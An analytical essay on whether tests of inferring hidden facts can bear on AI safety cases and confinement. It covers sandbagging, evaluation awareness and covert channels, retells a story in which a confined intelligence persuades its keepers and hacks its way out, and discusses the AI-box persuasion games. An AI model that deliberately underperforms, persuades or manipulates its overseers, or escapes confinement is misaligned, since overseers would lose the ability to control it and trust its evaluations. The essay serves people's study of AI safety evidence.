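# Whether tests of reasoning about hidden facts can serve as evidence of AI safety

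## What does a test of reasoning about hidden facts measure, and what could it show?

In a test of reasoning about hidden facts, a person or an AI system must work out an unstated fact from indirect evidence. In one version, which an internet forum has run as a contest, the solver gets an unexplained binary file, a long string of zeros and ones, and has to find the program that produced it. A sensible start is to guess what the bits encode (text, an image, a list of decimal numbers) and check whether any of these readings reveals a pattern. If one does, the solver still has to find the rule behind it. Anyone can easily check an answer by running the proposed program and comparing its output with the file.

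Such puzzles matter to AI safety because developers deliberately withhold some information from AI systems, and a system that is very good at filling gaps might infer it. Confinement, also called boxing, means limiting what an AI system can learn about the outside world and how it can affect it, for example by running it on a computer with no internet connection. If the system can work out from a few clues who runs the computer and who reads its output, the limit on what it can learn is weaker than it looks. A score on a test of such puzzles might therefore be evidence of how dangerous a system is and how well its developers could confine it, depending on what exactly the test measures and what else has to be true.

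A hidden fact is one that a system has not been told and must infer from indirect evidence. Whether a fact is hidden depends on the system. If a model's training text included both the binary file and its program, the program is not hidden from that model, and the test measures memory.

Some hidden facts are about the world, such as the program that produced a file, a law of physics, or the rules of an unfamiliar game. Reasoning about these facts is the easiest to test, because the tester can invent a rule that nobody has written down and then score the answer exactly.

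Others are about people, such as who wrote an unsigned letter or which city the writer lives in. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives the example that a model might recognise, from style and content, who is behind a carefully anonymous Twitter account, while a human safety tester in a hurry would probably miss it. Here the tester usually needs writing by real people. That makes it harder to tell whether the model inferred the answer or remembered it, because it may have seen the same text with the name attached.

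The remaining hidden facts are about the system's own situation, such as which company trained it, whether anyone monitors its output, and whether the present conversation is a test. Situational awareness is a system's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in, and its ability to use that knowledge. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists it as a dangerous capability and includes under it knowing where the company's servers are and who has administrative access. Evaluation awareness is a system's narrower ability to recognise that someone is testing it. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, counts this ability among the possible sources of large-scale risk. Evaluation awareness is awkward to test because, during a test, the right answer to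 "is this a test?" is always yes. A system that always answers yes would get full marks, so the tester has to mix in records of ordinary use to find out whether the system can tell the two apart.

Reasoning about hidden facts is easiest to measure cleanly when the facts concern invented files, but a confined system could make more direct use of facts about its own situation. Anyone who draws a conclusion about confinement from a file puzzle is therefore assuming that skill at reasoning about the files carries over to reasoning about the system's own situation, which is an empirical claim.

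### Capability, propensity and elicitation

A capability evaluation tests what a system can do when it tries. For example, an evaluator might give a model the binary file and tell it to find the program by any means it likes. Propensity is what a system tends to do when it is free to choose. A model shows a propensity if it is given an anonymous letter to proofread and starts guessing the writer's name without being asked. *PropensityBench*, a set of tests for language models, makes the same distinction between what a model can do and what it would do if it had dangerous abilities available. *Thinking about propensity evaluations* gives the example of GPT-3.5, an older model that usually declined requests for harmful text but could write it, and did so when users found prompts that got around its refusals.

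Voudouris (2026) treats both capabilities and propensities as dispositions, like the fragility of a glass. We measure fragility by finding the force at which the glass breaks, and averaging the results of assorted knocks would be a poor substitute. Similarly, to measure how well a model infers rules, a tester should make the rules harder step by step and record how performance changes. To measure a propensity, the tester should vary the incentives or cues and see how the behaviour shifts. On this view, a single pass rate on puzzles that nobody has graded for difficulty is close to uninterpretable.

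Elicitation is the prompting, tools or training that testers use to bring out a system's best performance on a test. For example, testers might let the model write and run code while it studies the binary file. Without that help, the model may score low only because it had to do long arithmetic without running code. A more worrying possibility is sandbagging, which means deliberately scoring below one's ability. Under the EU Code, developers should minimise the risk of both inadequate elicitation and sandbagging, and should elicit at least as skilfully as the people who might plausibly misuse the model.

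Redwood Research uses "capability evaluation" in a more demanding sense, to mean a procedure that gives an upper bound on how badly a model will do on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The developer picks the measure, builds a stand-in task, elicits the best performance it can, and extrapolates from the task to the deployment. Suppose the developer worries that a model will misbehave whenever it has worked out that nobody is checking. The measure might be the number of harmful acts per month that go unnoticed, and the stand-in task might be telling monitored sessions from unmonitored ones. The developer then has to estimate the number of harmful acts from a percentage on that task, which is a large extrapolation.

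A developer would have to take that step publicly in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, a developer might argue that a model is fit for public release because it failed every test of certain dangerous skills, and explain why a model without those skills could not do serious harm. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. Its example objective is to keep the chance of an event that kills a thousand or more people below one in ten million per year. The system is presumed unsafe until the developer has made a convincing argument that it is safe.

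A test score can only serve as evidence in a safety case, and a separate argument has to connect it to the objective. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, complain that the usual argument in AI safety cases is that a system is safe because its developer could not find anything wrong with it at the time of release. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that the absence of crashes during tests is only one item in the argument for their safety.

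### Two inferences from a score

People want to draw two conclusions from tests of this kind. The first is that a system with a low score cannot do serious harm. The second is that a system with a high score is dangerous, or that nobody could confine it. These are different inferences, although each looks like the reverse of the other.

A low score shows that a system cannot do serious harm only if three conditions hold. First, the score must reflect the best the system can do, so the testers must have elicited its abilities well and the system must not have underperformed on purpose. Second, failure on the test must imply failure on the hidden facts that would matter in real use. Third, serious harm must require the ability being tested, because a system that could do the damage without inferring anything hidden could fail every puzzle and still be dangerous. The third condition is easy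 to overlook and hard to establish. Google DeepMind has argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals, because such harm would take both stealth and situational awareness. Six outside reviewers judged in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) that the company had not established that such harm requires both.

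Weak elicitation and sandbagging can hide an ability but cannot create one, so they are not a concern when a system scores high. The success may still have come from something other than inference, such as a lucky guess, a leaked answer or a memorised text. For a high score to show that a system is dangerous or impossible to confine, the skill must also carry over from the test to the facts that matter. A further, large assumption is that the skill is enough to support the conclusion, given the system's other abilities and its access. The two conclusions are separate, and either could be true without the other. Working out that a server is behind a locked door does not open the door. A system that infers a great deal might still be easy to confine if confinement depends on limiting its access, but hard to confine if it depends on keeping facts from it.

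A high score also doesn't show that a model would do harm, because an able system does harm only if it tends to or if somebody directs it to. Shevlane and colleagues propose, as a rule of thumb, that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm *assuming* misuse or misalignment, where misalignment means that the model's aims differ from those its developers intended. This is a reasonable rule for deciding how careful to be, but it assumes misuse or misalignment and so provides no evidence of either. It also concerns a whole profile of abilities, of which skill at inference would be one.

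Inferring from a low score that a model will not cause harm assumes that the ability is necessary for harm, while inferring from a high score that it will cause harm assumes that the ability is sufficient. Each assumption needs its own evidence. An ability could easily be neither necessary nor sufficient, and then even a well-designed test could not establish whether the model will cause harm.

### When a score is evidence

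Both inferences are uncertain, so it helps to have a way of saying how far a result should move someone's opinion. The standard tool is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before the result comes in, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The result supports the claim if the ratio is above 1 and counts against it if the ratio is below 1. The view that evidence *is* a likelihood ratio is an old one in statistics, and *Phantom Evidence* (2026) traces it to I. J. Good and Richard Royall. Good measured the weight of evidence by the logarithm of the ratio. In base 2 the unit is the bit, and one bit in favour of a claim doubles its odds.

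Suppose a woman thinks her neighbour is as likely to be home as not, which is odds of 1 to 1. She knows that his lamp is on 60 percent of the evenings when he is in and 5 percent of the evenings when he is away. If she looks and the lamp is on, she multiplies the odds by 0.60/0.05 = 12, so the chance that he is in rises to about 92 percent. If the lamp is off, she multiplies them by 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42, and the chance falls only to about 30 percent. The same glance can therefore give her about 3.6 bits of evidence that he is in or about 1.2 bits that he is away.

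Her starting odds also matter. If he had said he would be abroad all month, and she had put the odds that he was in at 1 to 50, the same lit window would have raised them to only 12 to 50, a probability of about 19 percent. If a timer lights his lamp every evening, whether or not he is in, the ratio is 1 and the lit lamp is no evidence that he is in.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to safety tests in which evaluators try to provoke harmful behaviour. If a procedure would provoke it from 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones, a single failure to provoke it shifts the odds by a factor of nine towards safety. If the procedure would succeed 90 percent of the time against either, a failure provides no evidence either way. Kaur also considers rare behaviour, using a test of 520 prompts meant to distinguish a model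 that does harm once in 1,000 prompts from one that does so once in 2,000. A clean result is 0.77 times as likely from the more harmful model as from the less harmful one, so it is only weak evidence that the model is the less harmful of the two.

The same calculation shows why a single test of reasoning about hidden facts can support one of the two inferences but not the other. Suppose 99 percent of dangerous systems and 80 percent of harmless ones pass an easy test. A pass multiplies the odds of danger by only 1.24, while a fail divides them by 20. Now suppose 10 percent of dangerous systems and 0.5 percent of harmless ones pass a very hard test. A pass multiplies the odds of danger by 20, while a fail barely changes them, multiplying them by 0.90.

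Nobody has a set of dangerous and harmless systems from which to measure real frequencies, so in practice the two probabilities have to come from argument. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case tried something like this by asking, for each claim, whether the evidence would be more expected if the claim were true. They reported that the exercise sharpened their thinking but that its outputs were not directly useful. Still, the ratio shows where a doubtful premise matters. If one dangerous system in five failed the easy test on purpose, while harmless systems always tried, the share of dangerous systems that fail would rise from 1 percent to about 21 percent, against 20 percent of the harmless ones. The ratio for a low score would then be 1.04, so a low score would no longer be twenty times as likely from a harmless system as from a dangerous one.

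## Why is skill at inference thought to make an AI hard to confine?

The confinement problem began with ordinary programs. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. A tax program, for example, has to see the customer's income, and the customer wants to be sure that it won't pass the figures to the program's owner. Stopping the program from sending messages or writing files that the owner can read isn't enough. If the owner gets a copy of the bill, the amount charged can carry a few bits of the customer's data. The load that the program puts on the computer can also carry a message, because another program running at the same time can detect the effect on the machine's performance. Lampson called this last kind of route a covert channel, meaning one not intended for passing information at all.

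A program that never calls on any other program would be safe, but Lampson thought this rule "quite impractical", since even routine requests to the operating system can leak data. He proposed instead to list every channel and block each one, though he doubted there was a rigorous way to find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. A customer willing to accept some leakage might more easily limit how much information the covert channels can carry. Lampson also observed that a leak generally leaves no sign, unlike a malfunction, which shows up as wrong answers.

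The program doesn't need to be intelligent for any of this, because its owner designs the leak and knows how to read the bill. A confined AI system may have no such partner outside, which would make a covert channel out of its box less useful to it. But information can also come in by routes that nobody intended. The wording, timing and topic of a question are all evidence about the person who asked it. The worry is that an AI system skilled at inference would use this evidence, which an ordinary program does not.

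In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers asked how people might safely study AI systems more intelligent than themselves. He suggested building them inside a simulated world from which nothing could leak out, an ideal he called the leakproof singularity. "Singularity" is a common name for a rapid succession of ever more intelligent machines, each designing the next. He then argued that nobody could achieve this ideal, because people learn nothing from a simulation unless they look at it, and looking lets out information that affects them. A system that knew enough about its observers could behave in whatever way would lead them to release it.

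Chalmers concluded that the designers would also have to restrict what information goes into the system. They should not talk to it or give it human texts, and they should leave as few hints as possible that anybody had designed its world. Some hints would remain, because a clever enough system could learn about its designers from the world they had built. He expected a system far beyond human intelligence to get out anyway if it wanted to, but thought the precautions worth taking with the less advanced systems that would come first. Developers of language models do nearly the opposite, training their models on an enormous quantity of human writing and then inviting people to talk to them.

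A less drastic idea is to let the AI answer questions but not act in the world in any other way. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) analyses this kind of system, called an Oracle AI. In a companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong discusses ways to limit what an Oracle can learn and communicate. He thinks it would be very useful to restrict its output, for instance to "yes", "no" and "undetermined". Each such answer carries at most about 1.6 bits, so this is close to Lampson's idea of capping a channel's capacity. Of three further measures, Armstrong ranks resetting the Oracle after each run first, because it prevents some kinds of long-term plan. Lampson had likewise required that a confined program remember nothing between calls. Armstrong ranks running the Oracle in nested simulations second and restricting its input third.

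Input restrictions come last because of what an Oracle can infer. Armstrong writes that an Oracle "can deduce huge amounts of information from any question we ask". His argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. An ideal reasoner would favour explanations of a question that correspond to short programs, and what the question gives away depends on those explanations. Nobody can compute this exactly, but a superintelligence would approximate it better than its questioners could, so outside a few closed situations they would not know how much they had revealed.

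This argument shows only that the questioners couldn't tell how much information had leaked to the system, not that the amount was huge. That is still a problem for a developer whose safety case relies on the system's ignorance of the people overseeing it. The developer would need some positive reason to believe in that ignorance, and having told the system very little would not be enough.

Armstrong describes one case in which withholding information does help. Suppose the keepers ask several quite different Oracles the same question, and the Oracles cannot communicate with each other. A lie would work only if they all told the same one, which is less likely if none of them knows the others' goals.

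### A story about confinement

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, made the case for the power of inference in his short story *That Alien Message* (2008). In the story, humanity is the confined system. The average person has an IQ of 140 on our scale, and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein.

One night the stars begin to change, one per second, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer. The changes are timed to arrive in a regular sequence only at Earth. Each star supplies one bit, depending on whether it brightens or dims. After about five hours, people notice that the sequence began to approximately repeat at the 16,385th bit, which suggests the second row of a picture. Each row has 512 cells of 32 bits. The stars stop after 256 rows, so the whole message is 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits, or about half a megabyte, and takes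 about 48.5 days to arrive.

Researchers then spend years studying the grid, and two theories survive. In one, the grid is a flat picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. In the other, it encodes a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that changes step by step according to a fixed rule. To guard against theories that merely fit the data they were built on, the researchers recruit brilliant students who have never seen the message, show them the first 32 rows, and check how well the students' theories predict the other 224.

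After ten years of this work, the matter is still unsettled. Then a second grid arrives, and its first 128 bits are enough to show that the objects in the five-dimensional space have moved slightly. None of the leading automaton theories predicted this. A third grid, a decade later, shows how the motion changes and forces a major revision of the physics. By the fifth grid, people's predictions of the picture are almost exactly right.

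Over the following millennia, the frames show creatures using tentacles to move objects and make signs, trying to teach humanity the word "rock". People infer that their universe is a simulation on the creatures' computer and that the creatures are not very bright. Evolutionary psychologists work out how such beings might have evolved and how to persuade them to open the box, while everyone takes care to look stupid. A million years later, the creatures finally explain how to signal back. Humanity persuades them to grant it internet access, reads their physics papers, and breaks into some of their computers, which it uses to gain the means to act physically in their world. Half a billion years pass for humanity between the creatures' first words and the escape, but only three days pass for the creatures, who never suspect anything.

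Halfway through, Yudkowsky states a moral that is more about evidence than confinement. He argues that even Einstein used his observations very inefficiently, and that a superintelligence might think of general relativity after seeing three frames of a falling apple. Some critics dispute the claim about the apple. Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from finite data, but argues that this doesn't make the limit low. He compares it to the power of a supernova, which is also limited but far too great for a flameproof suit to protect against.

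### The argument step by step

Taken as an argument about AI, the story has five premises:

1. The system learns how the outside world works from a small amount of data.
2. It learns about its keepers, including what they want and how to persuade them.
3. It finds a way to act on them, or on the world through them.
4. It wants to get out.
5. The keepers do not notice in time to stop it.

Confinement fails if an AI system can learn enough about the world and its keepers, has a means of acting, wants to get out, and goes unnoticed. A test of reasoning about hidden facts bears on the first of these conditions. A puzzle about an unexplained binary file tests whether the system can learn the rules of an unfamiliar world, while working out who wrote an anonymous letter is closer to learning about its keepers. Neither provides evidence that the system has a means of acting, which depends on its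 access and its other abilities. Whether it wants to get out is a question of propensity, and whether the keepers notice depends largely on how well they watch.

Suppose, for illustration, that a woman gives the first of the five premises a 50 percent probability, and each later one 50 percent if all the earlier ones are true. The probability that all five are true is then about 3 percent. If a perfect test result made her certain that the system could learn everything it needed about the world and its keepers, that probability would rise to 12.5 percent. This fourfold increase is more than a real test would justify, and it would still leave an 87.5 percent probability that the system had no way to act, didn't want to, or got caught.

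She has to take the earlier premises as given when she estimates the later ones, because they are connected. A system that understands its keepers will persuade them more easily, and will hide from them more easily if it knows what they check. But some barriers work equally well against a system that knows all about them. Armstrong says that an Oracle might conceivably hack a very advanced lock but, without limbs, could not kick down a wall. He therefore recommends simple physical precautions, and he expects a well-designed physical box to stop every escape except one that relies on the people outside.

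### How well does the analogy hold?

Humanity has far more time to think than the creatures do in *That Alien Message*. If half a billion years pass in three of the creatures' days, humanity lives about 60 billion times as fast. The ten years between grids last about five thousandths of a second for the creatures. The half hour in which the creatures learn to trust their prisoners gives humanity about three and a half million years to prepare.

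Armstrong illustrates a great advantage with an AI that reasons a thousand times faster than a human. Half an hour would give that system three weeks to prepare, and three days would give it about eight years. This would be a serious advantage over a human keeper, but a much smaller one than in the story, where a whole planet of researchers also works in parallel.

A defender can reply that Yudkowsky needed all those years because his characters are only human. He cannot show readers a mind that reasons much better than theirs, so he shows many clever people with a very long time to think, and he says they come nowhere near the theoretical limits. A real superintelligence might need much less time. This is a fair reply, but it makes the conclusion depend on how good a particular system is at inference, which has to be measured and cannot be learned from a story.

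The story's prisoners also have much more data than half a megabyte. They work out most of the physics from a handful of grids, but if the grids keep arriving at one per decade, humanity has received about 100,000 of them, or some 50 gigabytes, before it can send a single bit back. Many of these grids presumably show the keepers, who are trying to teach. The story therefore illustrates learning physics from very little data, but it barely addresses learning psychology that way, which matters more for an escape that depends on persuasion.

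Even humanity's physics remains incomplete until it reads the creatures' research papers, which it can do only because the creatures have connected it to their internet. That connection is their worst mistake. Without it, humanity would have had only its theories and a channel for talking to the creatures, who were still teaching it simple words such as "rock".

The ending also isn't evidence that such keepers would be fooled. Yudkowsky made the creatures slow and dim, and could as easily have written a scene in which one of them looks through the logs. He also hardly needs to explain why the prisoners want to get out, because they are human and the reader is on their side. An AI system might not want to get out. The story shows that the five premises fit together into a possible sequence of events, but not how likely any of the premises is.

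Yudkowsky also gives his prisoners a way to signal back. This assumption is easier to defend, because any useful system needs an outgoing channel. People who build an AI system to answer questions will read its answers. Chalmers made the same point about simulated worlds, and it also applies to Lampson's customer, who has little reason to run a tax program without reading the result.

However, outgoing channels differ greatly in size. An Oracle that can reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined" would need about 10,000 answers to spell out a letter of 2,000 characters, at eight bits per character, which would give its keepers plenty of time to become suspicious. A narrow channel is still not harmless, because, as Armstrong notes, the Oracle could influence its keepers through its answers, for example by steering their research in a direction it preferred. But the defender's reply establishes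 only that there will be some channel, and the argument works only if that channel is wide enough for the escape in question.

In practice, developers often give AI systems much wider access. Many can write and run programs or use the internet, and these systems may not need to persuade anybody to release them. The argument about skilled inference is most relevant when a system can only exchange text with a person who has the power to release it. Yudkowsky played the AI himself to try to find out whether text alone could be enough.

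### The AI-box role-plays

The games began in 2002 to settle an argument. Yudkowsky claimed that an AI more intelligent than any human could take over a human mind through a text-only terminal. His opponents said they could not imagine anything such an AI might say that would make them release it. So he offered to play the AI in a private chat, with the opponent as gatekeeper, and to pay ten dollars if the gatekeeper had not let him out by the end.

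Yudkowsky's page about the games lists rules that he wrote down after playing twice. The gatekeeper has to keep talking for an agreed time, at least two hours in the first two games, but may resist in any way, including by plain stubbornness. The AI player may not offer real money, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words that release the AI does not count as a win. The AI player also decides the results of any test that the gatekeeper performs inside the fiction, so if the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can declare that he has supplied one. This rule favours the AI player, although the gatekeeper does not have to be impressed.

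Yudkowsky won the first game in March 2002 and the second, for a stake of twenty dollars, that July. In *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008), he reports three more games, which he played after people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won one and lost two, bringing his total to three wins in five games, then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. Another player, Tuxedage, later reported further wins in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* and drew up modified rules after finding Yudkowsky's lacking.

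Nobody outside the five games knows how Yudkowsky won, because his rules let the players reveal only the outcome unless both agree to say more. He wanted to prevent readers from studying a winning argument and deciding that it would never have worked on *them*. This is a reasonable precaution against hindsight, but it also prevents anyone from finding out whether the same argument would work on a different gatekeeper. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

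The wins are anecdotes, but even one genuine win by a human playing the AI is a counterexample, at least in a game, to the claim that nobody with a firm resolve could ever be talked into opening the box. It is less clear what the wins imply about a real gatekeeper. The players knew that there was no AI at the other end and that they would lose some money and a little pride if they gave in. A real gatekeeper would have much stronger reasons to refuse. But a real AI might be able to deliver what it promised, and it would have more than an evening to persuade the gatekeeper.

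The games provide much less evidence about inference. They didn't require players to work out a hidden fact that anyone could score. Yudkowsky already spoke the gatekeeper's language and knew people from living among them, and his rules assume by default that the gatekeeper is familiar with the AI project. He may have won by inferring his opponents' weak points during the conversation, but without transcripts nobody can tell. To test whether inference helps, someone would have to vary the AI player's skill at it, hold persuasiveness fixed, and see whether the number of wins changed.

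The wins suggest that persuading a gatekeeper does not always take superhuman inference, since a human managed it three times. A persuasive system that had learned about people from its training text might manage it too, even if it could infer nothing from an unexplained binary file.

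## How much can any reasoner infer from limited evidence?

Whether skilled inference threatens confinement depends partly on how much a small amount of data can reveal, which can be measured in bits. A reasoner gains one bit from the answer to a yes-or-no question that splits the remaining possibilities into equal halves, so singling out one of N equally likely options takes log₂(N) bits. For the roughly 8 billion people alive, that is about 33 bits, so 33 well-chosen answers could in principle identify anyone on Earth.

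A few everyday clues can supply those bits. Suppose an unsigned letter reveals that its writer lives in a particular city of 250,000 people. One person in 32,000 worldwide lives there, so the clue provides 15 bits. If the writer also mentions a job that one resident in 2,000 has, that adds 11 bits and leaves about 125 candidates. The writer's birthday adds 8.5 bits and will probably leave one candidate.

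These figures can be added only because the clues are independent and certain. For example, naming the country would add nothing once the city is known. If each clue were fallible and only doubled the odds that a given woman wrote the letter, 33 clues would raise her odds from 1 in 8 billion to about even, and ten more would raise them to about 1,000 to 1.

No reasoner can expect to gain more than one bit of information from a yes-or-no answer. Somebody who asks whether the writer is the Pope would gain all 33 bits needed to identify the writer from a yes, but will almost certainly hear a no, which gives almost no information. Yudkowsky grants this limit in *That Alien Message*, and also that a redundant message conveys no more than its compressed version. He judges people's use of evidence against the ideal of Solomonoff induction.

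### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff induction is an uncomputable ideal of inference that weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity. Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematical theory of information, proposed it in 1964. As Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, explain, almost any problem of inference can be restated as predicting how a string of data will continue. The method does this in four steps:

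1. Treat every program for some fixed general-purpose computer as a hypothesis. What the program predicts is whatever it prints.
2. Give a program that is L bits long the weight 2^(−L), so that each extra bit of length halves the weight. This is the chance of producing the program by flipping a coin for each bit.
3. When data arrive, delete every program whose output contradicts them.
4. To predict the next bit, compare the total weight of the surviving programs that print 0 next with the total weight of those that print 1.

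Suppose only three programs exist. An 8-bit program prints zeros forever, a 10-bit program prints 01 over and over, and a 13-bit program prints 01 five times and then ones forever. Their weights are in the ratio 32 to 8 to 1. All three print 0 first. For the second bit, the method gives 0 a probability of 32/41, or 78 percent. The bit turns out to be 1, which eliminates the 8-bit program. The other two print the same next eight bits. For the eleventh bit, the method gives 0 a probability of 8/9. If that bit is 0, only the 10-bit program is left, and the method will predict every later bit correctly.

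The full method starts with infinitely many programs but can make only a limited number of mistakes. Suppose that the shortest program that prints the true sequence is K bits long (K is the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity), and that the method always predicts the bit with more weight behind it. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, because the programs that predicted the wrong bit held at least that much. The total weight starts at 1 or less and never falls below 2^(−K), the weight of the shortest correct program. It can therefore halve at most K times, so the method makes at most K mistakes, however long the sequence is.

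Rathmanner and Hutter give the bound in terms of probabilities. Let M(x_t | earlier bits) be the probability that the method gives to the bit that actually comes at step t. Then

sum over all t of [1 − M(x_t | earlier bits)] ≤ K ln 2

Since ln 2 is about 0.69, the probabilities that the method ever assigns to wrong bits add up to at most about 0.69 × K. In 1978, Solomonoff proved a more general version for data with randomness, such as tosses of a biased coin. In this version, K is the length of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities, and the expected sum of the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities is at most K ln 2 plus a constant.

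The bound limits prediction errors, but it doesn't guarantee that the reasoner will find the right explanation. If two theories predict exactly the same data forever, no amount of data will separate them, although one may still have more weight because it is simpler. Theories may also agree on everything seen so far and make different predictions later, as the 10-bit and 13-bit programs did at the eleventh bit. The bound limits the total number of mistakes, but not when they occur.

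Solomonoff induction is weakest where data are scarce. The length of a program depends on the computer it is written for, and there is no agreed way to choose that computer. Rathmanner and Hutter note that for any short string and any continuation of it, some choice of computer makes the method predict that continuation. The choice matters less as data accumulate. But a superintelligence drawing conclusions from three video frames would be working from a short string, unless it also had a great deal of earlier data.

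Nobody can carry out Solomonoff induction, because some programs run forever without printing the next bit and no general procedure can identify all of them. Rathmanner and Hutter regard the method as a gold standard, comparable to perfect play in chess, and say that the existing approximations are either infeasible or fairly crude. A proof that even Solomonoff induction could not infer some fact would show that no real system could, but a proof that it could infer the fact would be little evidence that any machine somebody might build could do the same.

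### Limits that more intelligence does not remove

A reasoner can learn nothing about a fact from data that are statistically independent of it. Yudkowsky himself makes this point, though he states the condition as zero correlation across all the worlds the reasoner considers possible, which is weaker than independence. If a keeper rolls dice to decide which of an AI system's conversations to read, nothing in a conversation can show whether she will read it. But few facts are as isolated as a dice roll. Most things that people say or build share causes with other facts about them, and even a weak correlation provides some evidence.

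Noise can hide a real correlation. Averaging n independent measurements reduces random error by a factor of √n, so if a signal is a thousand times smaller than the noise in one measurement, it takes about a million measurements to reduce the error to the size of the signal. Averaging does not reduce an error that pushes every measurement in the same direction. A cleverer analyst can extract more information from a recording, but can't recover what the instrument failed to capture.

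Other facts are fully determined by the data but still out of reach, because working them out would take too much computation. For example, suppose a long English message is encrypted with a 256-bit key. In practice only one key turns it back into readable English, so the encrypted text contains everything needed to identify the message. Solomonoff induction could recover the message because it ignores running time. A real machine testing a billion billion keys per second would need more than 10^51 years to try them all, and nobody knows a shortcut that would make the search feasible for a good cipher.

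The same obstacle can prevent a machine from learning a rule from examples, even if the rule is fairly short and the examples are plentiful. Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, studied learners that use labelled examples to find a rule that predicts the labels of new ones. They showed that an efficient method for learning arbitrary Boolean formulae, which combine true-or-false inputs with "and", "or" and "not", would also break several well-known cryptosystems. This holds however the learner represents its rule. So if those cryptosystems are secure, no such method exists.

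In *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, Angluin and Kharitonov found that a learner has no efficient way to predict the labels for Boolean formulae in general, even if it can choose its own examples as a scientist chooses experiments. This result assumes that certain problems, such as factoring large numbers of a particular kind, are intractable.

These theorems rest on unproved assumptions, and a large quantum computer would invalidate the assumption that factoring is hard. They also concern the hardest cases, whereas the laws of physics and the habits of office workers were not designed to resist analysis, and people have learned a good deal about both. But the theorems do rule out the argument that a superintelligence must be able to find any rule simple enough to write down, given enough examples.

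*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) starts from the same gap between an ideal observer and a real one. Standard measures of information assume unlimited computing power, so the paper proposes epiplexity, a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. It leaves out whatever looks random to such an observer. For example, a short program called a pseudorandom number generator can produce output that passes for coin flips. An ideal reasoner would see a very simple file, while a real one would see noise. The length of the hidden program is therefore a poor guide to the difficulty of a puzzle about an unexplained file.

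Better instruments can reduce noise, and a leaked key defeats encryption, but both require access to something outside the data rather than more intelligence. The two sides in a long argument about an apple disagree about how far intelligence alone could get.

### The falling apple

Yudkowsky claims that three webcam frames of a falling apple would lead a superintelligence to consider general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. He allows that it might still favour Newton's theory, but says Einstein's would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration". He adds that it might guess general relativity from a single frame if it saw a bent blade of grass.

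In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a computational physicist who blogs as titotal argues that video frames of the apple don't contain the necessary evidence. Titotal concedes that a superintelligence could learn a lot from its first few images. Two frames of a slowly turning apple might suggest that the world contains solid objects in three dimensions, and a third would show that objects can accelerate. After that the returns diminish quickly, and the twenty-first frame shows almost nothing new.

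The frames also don't show that masses attract each other, which is the central idea of Newton's theory. They show an apple speeding up towards the bottom of the picture, which could happen if the ground exerted a constant force on everything, or if the camera were aboard an accelerating spaceship. To explain the fall by attraction between masses, the superintelligence would have to suppose that an unseen object about 10^25 times as heavy as the apple lies somewhere out of shot. The spaceship explanation is related to Einstein's starting point for general relativity, the observation that gravity and acceleration feel the same to somebody inside a closed room. The frames might therefore prompt that idea, but they could not show that it was correct.

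Perhaps a second apple would help, since the two should attract each other. titotal considers two apples of 0.1 kg each, half a metre apart. Newton's law gives the force between them:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r² = (6.67 × 10^−11 × 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10^−12 newtons

Dividing the force by the mass of one apple gives an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10^−11 m/s². The post's figure of 2 × 10^−12 is roughly ten times too small, apparently because it omits this division. With the corrected acceleration, apples starting from rest in empty space would each move about 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds, rather than the post's tenth of a nanometre, and would collide after about 30 hours rather than five days.

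The conclusion still holds after the correction. At 30 frames per second, three frames span a fifteenth of a second, during which the apples' mutual attraction would move each of them by about 6 × 10^−14 metres, roughly a thousandth of the radius of a hydrogen atom. The Earth's gravity would move them about two centimetres. A gentle breeze, which titotal estimates at 0.02 newtons, pushes an apple more than seven billion times as hard as the other apple pulls it. Averaging over many videos might not help, because two apples side by side could change the airflow so that it pushes them together every time. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the eighteenth century, but he needed lead balls of about 160 kg and a delicate balance shielded from draughts.

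General relativity is even harder to detect, because in everyday conditions its predictions are almost identical to Newton's. Early evidence for it came from Mercury's orbit, which drifts from Newton's prediction by about a hundredth of a degree per century, and from starlight that passes close to the Sun.

Commenters on the post replied that titotal was attacking a stronger claim than Yudkowsky had made. The post takes him to mean that the superintelligence would consider Newton's theory highly probable after three frames and give Einstein's a decent probability after two images. "Under consideration" is much weaker than "probable". One commenter pointed out that a superintelligence could consider far more theories than the three or four a person can, and that even the one it favoured most might have a low probability.

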